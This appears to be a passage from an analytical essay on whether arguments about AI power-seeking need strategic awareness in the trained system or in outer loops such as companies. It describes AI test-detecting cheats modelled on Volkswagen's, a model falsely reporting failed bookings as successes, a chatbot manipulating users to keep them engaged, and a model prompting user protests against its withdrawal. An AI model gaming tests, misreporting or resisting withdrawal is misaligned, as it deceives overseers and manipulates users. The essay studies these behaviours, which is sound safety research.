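In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. On a laboratory's rollers, a car's wheels turn while its steering wheel hardly moves, and the software used signs like this to switch on the full emissions controls. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

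People at Volkswagen knew what the emissions cheat was for. According to the facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, staff realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that both met American limits and sold well. When some engineers objected to the cheat, a senior manager told them to carry on and not get caught. After independent researchers measured the cars on the road in 2014, employees gave regulators false explanations and offered a software update that left the cheat in place. Some later destroyed documents.

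In 2021 the security technologist Bruce Schneier described how the same cheat could happen without anyone being aware of it. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design engine software that maximises performance while still passing the emissions test. Software that detected the test and behaved differently on the road would satisfy that request very well. A human engineer could not design such software without realising it was cheating, but an AI system could, because the request doesn't include the test's purpose, which is to keep the air clean. If the company's engineers could not follow how the software worked, they might see only that the car passed the test and drove well.

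Schneier's case is hypothetical, but Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs of his test. Kenton and colleagues' definition would count both Volkswagen's engineers and the search in Schneier's case as agents that aim to pass the test. If regulators began testing cars on public roads, the engineers would look for a different solution, and so would the search if the company ran it again with the new test.

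Carlsmith's questions do separate Volkswagen's case from Schneier's. When an outsider found the discrepancy, Volkswagen's staff invented excuses, though nobody had trained them for that situation. Schneier's search would do nothing, since it has no representation of regulators, and the company could run it again with a better test. Prosecutors used emails and witnesses to convict people at Volkswagen, but in Schneier's case the only useful evidence would be the engine's readings on the road and the instructions for the search. Even under the collective knowledge doctrine, there might be little knowledge to add up.

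The unaware version may not stay unaware, however. Once an engineer works out why the car does so well, the company has to decide whether to keep the software. If it does, people who can plan will be protecting a cheat that a blind search found. This is a likely way for awareness to enter an outer loop, and it doesn't require any AI system to understand anything.

### What the attribution would explain

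If every process that contains competent people counts as strategically aware, the label does not distinguish a dangerous chatbot company from a bakery, whose owner also knows what she would do with more ovens and what would happen if she fought an order to close. The label also does not explain why either business behaves as it does.

Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist replying to Okasha, argues that a scientific concept should be judged by its usefulness, especially in helping researchers form testable hypotheses. By that standard, describing a whole process as an agent is sometimes justified. Kenton and colleagues give an example from a common reinforcement learning design, in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" takes the action the critic rates highest. Separately, the actor only follows the critic's estimates and the critic only tries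 to predict accurately, so neither appears to be trying to change the world. Together they steer the world towards reward, which is clear when we describe the pair as one agent.

Likewise, if the chatbot company banned sad goodbyes but kept its retention target, we would expect another way of holding on to users to appear soon. We could not predict that from a description of the current model. Williams and colleagues saw a similar change in their model, which learned to talk users out of booking after a filter stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the prediction depends only on the process having a target and a supply of variants. Attributing awareness to the process would improve the prediction only if someone in the process could foresee the ban and prepare for it.

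Another objection is that the people in a process can correct it. OpenAI's staff noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update and reversed the update within days. In Critch's story, however, companies that do not automate heavily fall behind, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one problem can create another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would be less exposed to the economy but would depend much more on the government. They also cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. People inside those companies understood a great deal, and their understanding helped the companies resist correction. So having people in the process is reassuring only where those who see the harm can stop it without losing too much themselves.

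The pressure people apply to a system is also different from the pressure the system applies to the world. A company may test thousands of versions and select hard for retention, but this does not make the winning version push hard for anything. The pressure on the model ends when the tests stop, whereas a planner with its own goal would keep looking for ways around obstacles after training. Much of the talk about "optimisation" confuses the two kinds of pressure. Attributing awareness to the whole process encourages this confusion because it makes the model, the tests and the managers sound like a single determined opponent. Writers can avoid it by specifying whose behaviour would change if the obstacle changed, and how soon.

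### Three ways to repair the argument

The argument that AI systems will seek power assumes awareness in the trained system, and outer loops can produce some of the same behaviour without it. One could keep the assumption, move the awareness to the process, or argue without awareness at all. The choice matters in practice. Suppose that the chatbot company decides to withdraw its product:

| Repair | What it predicts | Who has to act |
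|---|---|---|
| Keep awareness in the trained system | An unaware model does nothing new, but an aware one may resist in ways that no earlier version has tried | Developers, who train and test the models |
| Move awareness to the process | Managers, investors and users press to keep the chatbot, and if it goes, a successor with similar habits replaces it | Boards, regulators and governments |
| Drop awareness and argue from how behaviour generalises | The model does whatever worked in similar situations during training and trials | Whoever chooses the training situations and the tests |

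Attributing awareness to the system rather than to the whole process preserves the part of the argument that outer loops cannot supply, which is the ability to respond well to a threat the first time it appears. On this view, selection is one way aware systems might come about. The drawback is that the view explains little about the imaginary chatbot or the flattering update, which would count as ordinary product faults.

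This repair also leaves developers some options, such as training systems to have only short-term objectives. Carlsmith discusses this option, since a system that cares about the next hour gains less from power it could use only next year. He thinks it might help, but expects companies to want systems that can work on long-term projects. He also warns that developers may struggle to keep the objectives short-term where training selects systems by their results. The tests by Krueger and colleagues, in which an outer loop made myopic learners act as if they valued the future, support that warning.

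Attributing awareness to the whole process makes sense for companies, since they do plan, and Volkswagen behaved as this view would predict. It is more doubtful for a market or a whole society, where nothing both holds the knowledge and makes the decisions. Critch and Kulveit's group base their predictions on competition and dependence, and those predictions would be the same without the word "awareness". Their remedies do call for different people to act, though.

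Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how far laws have become too complex for people to follow. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

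The remaining repair builds on the version of Carlsmith's argument that does without agents. In that version, a system gains power because behaviour that reliably produced some result carries over to a situation where power would help to produce it. The system doesn't need to know what power is. This account fits trained habits such as the chatbot's goodbyes, and researchers can test it by changing the situation and watching what carries over.

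The argument depends mostly on the claim that the behaviour will carry over. Carlsmith finds this plausible for systems trained across a wide enough range of situations. He thinks the case is weaker if training also penalised any power-seeking that developers could see, but leaves open how much of the tendency such penalties would remove. If the chatbot's company deleted every version that asks users to protest against a withdrawal, it would select against the request, which its staff can read in a transcript, but not against the attachment that would make users protest anyway.
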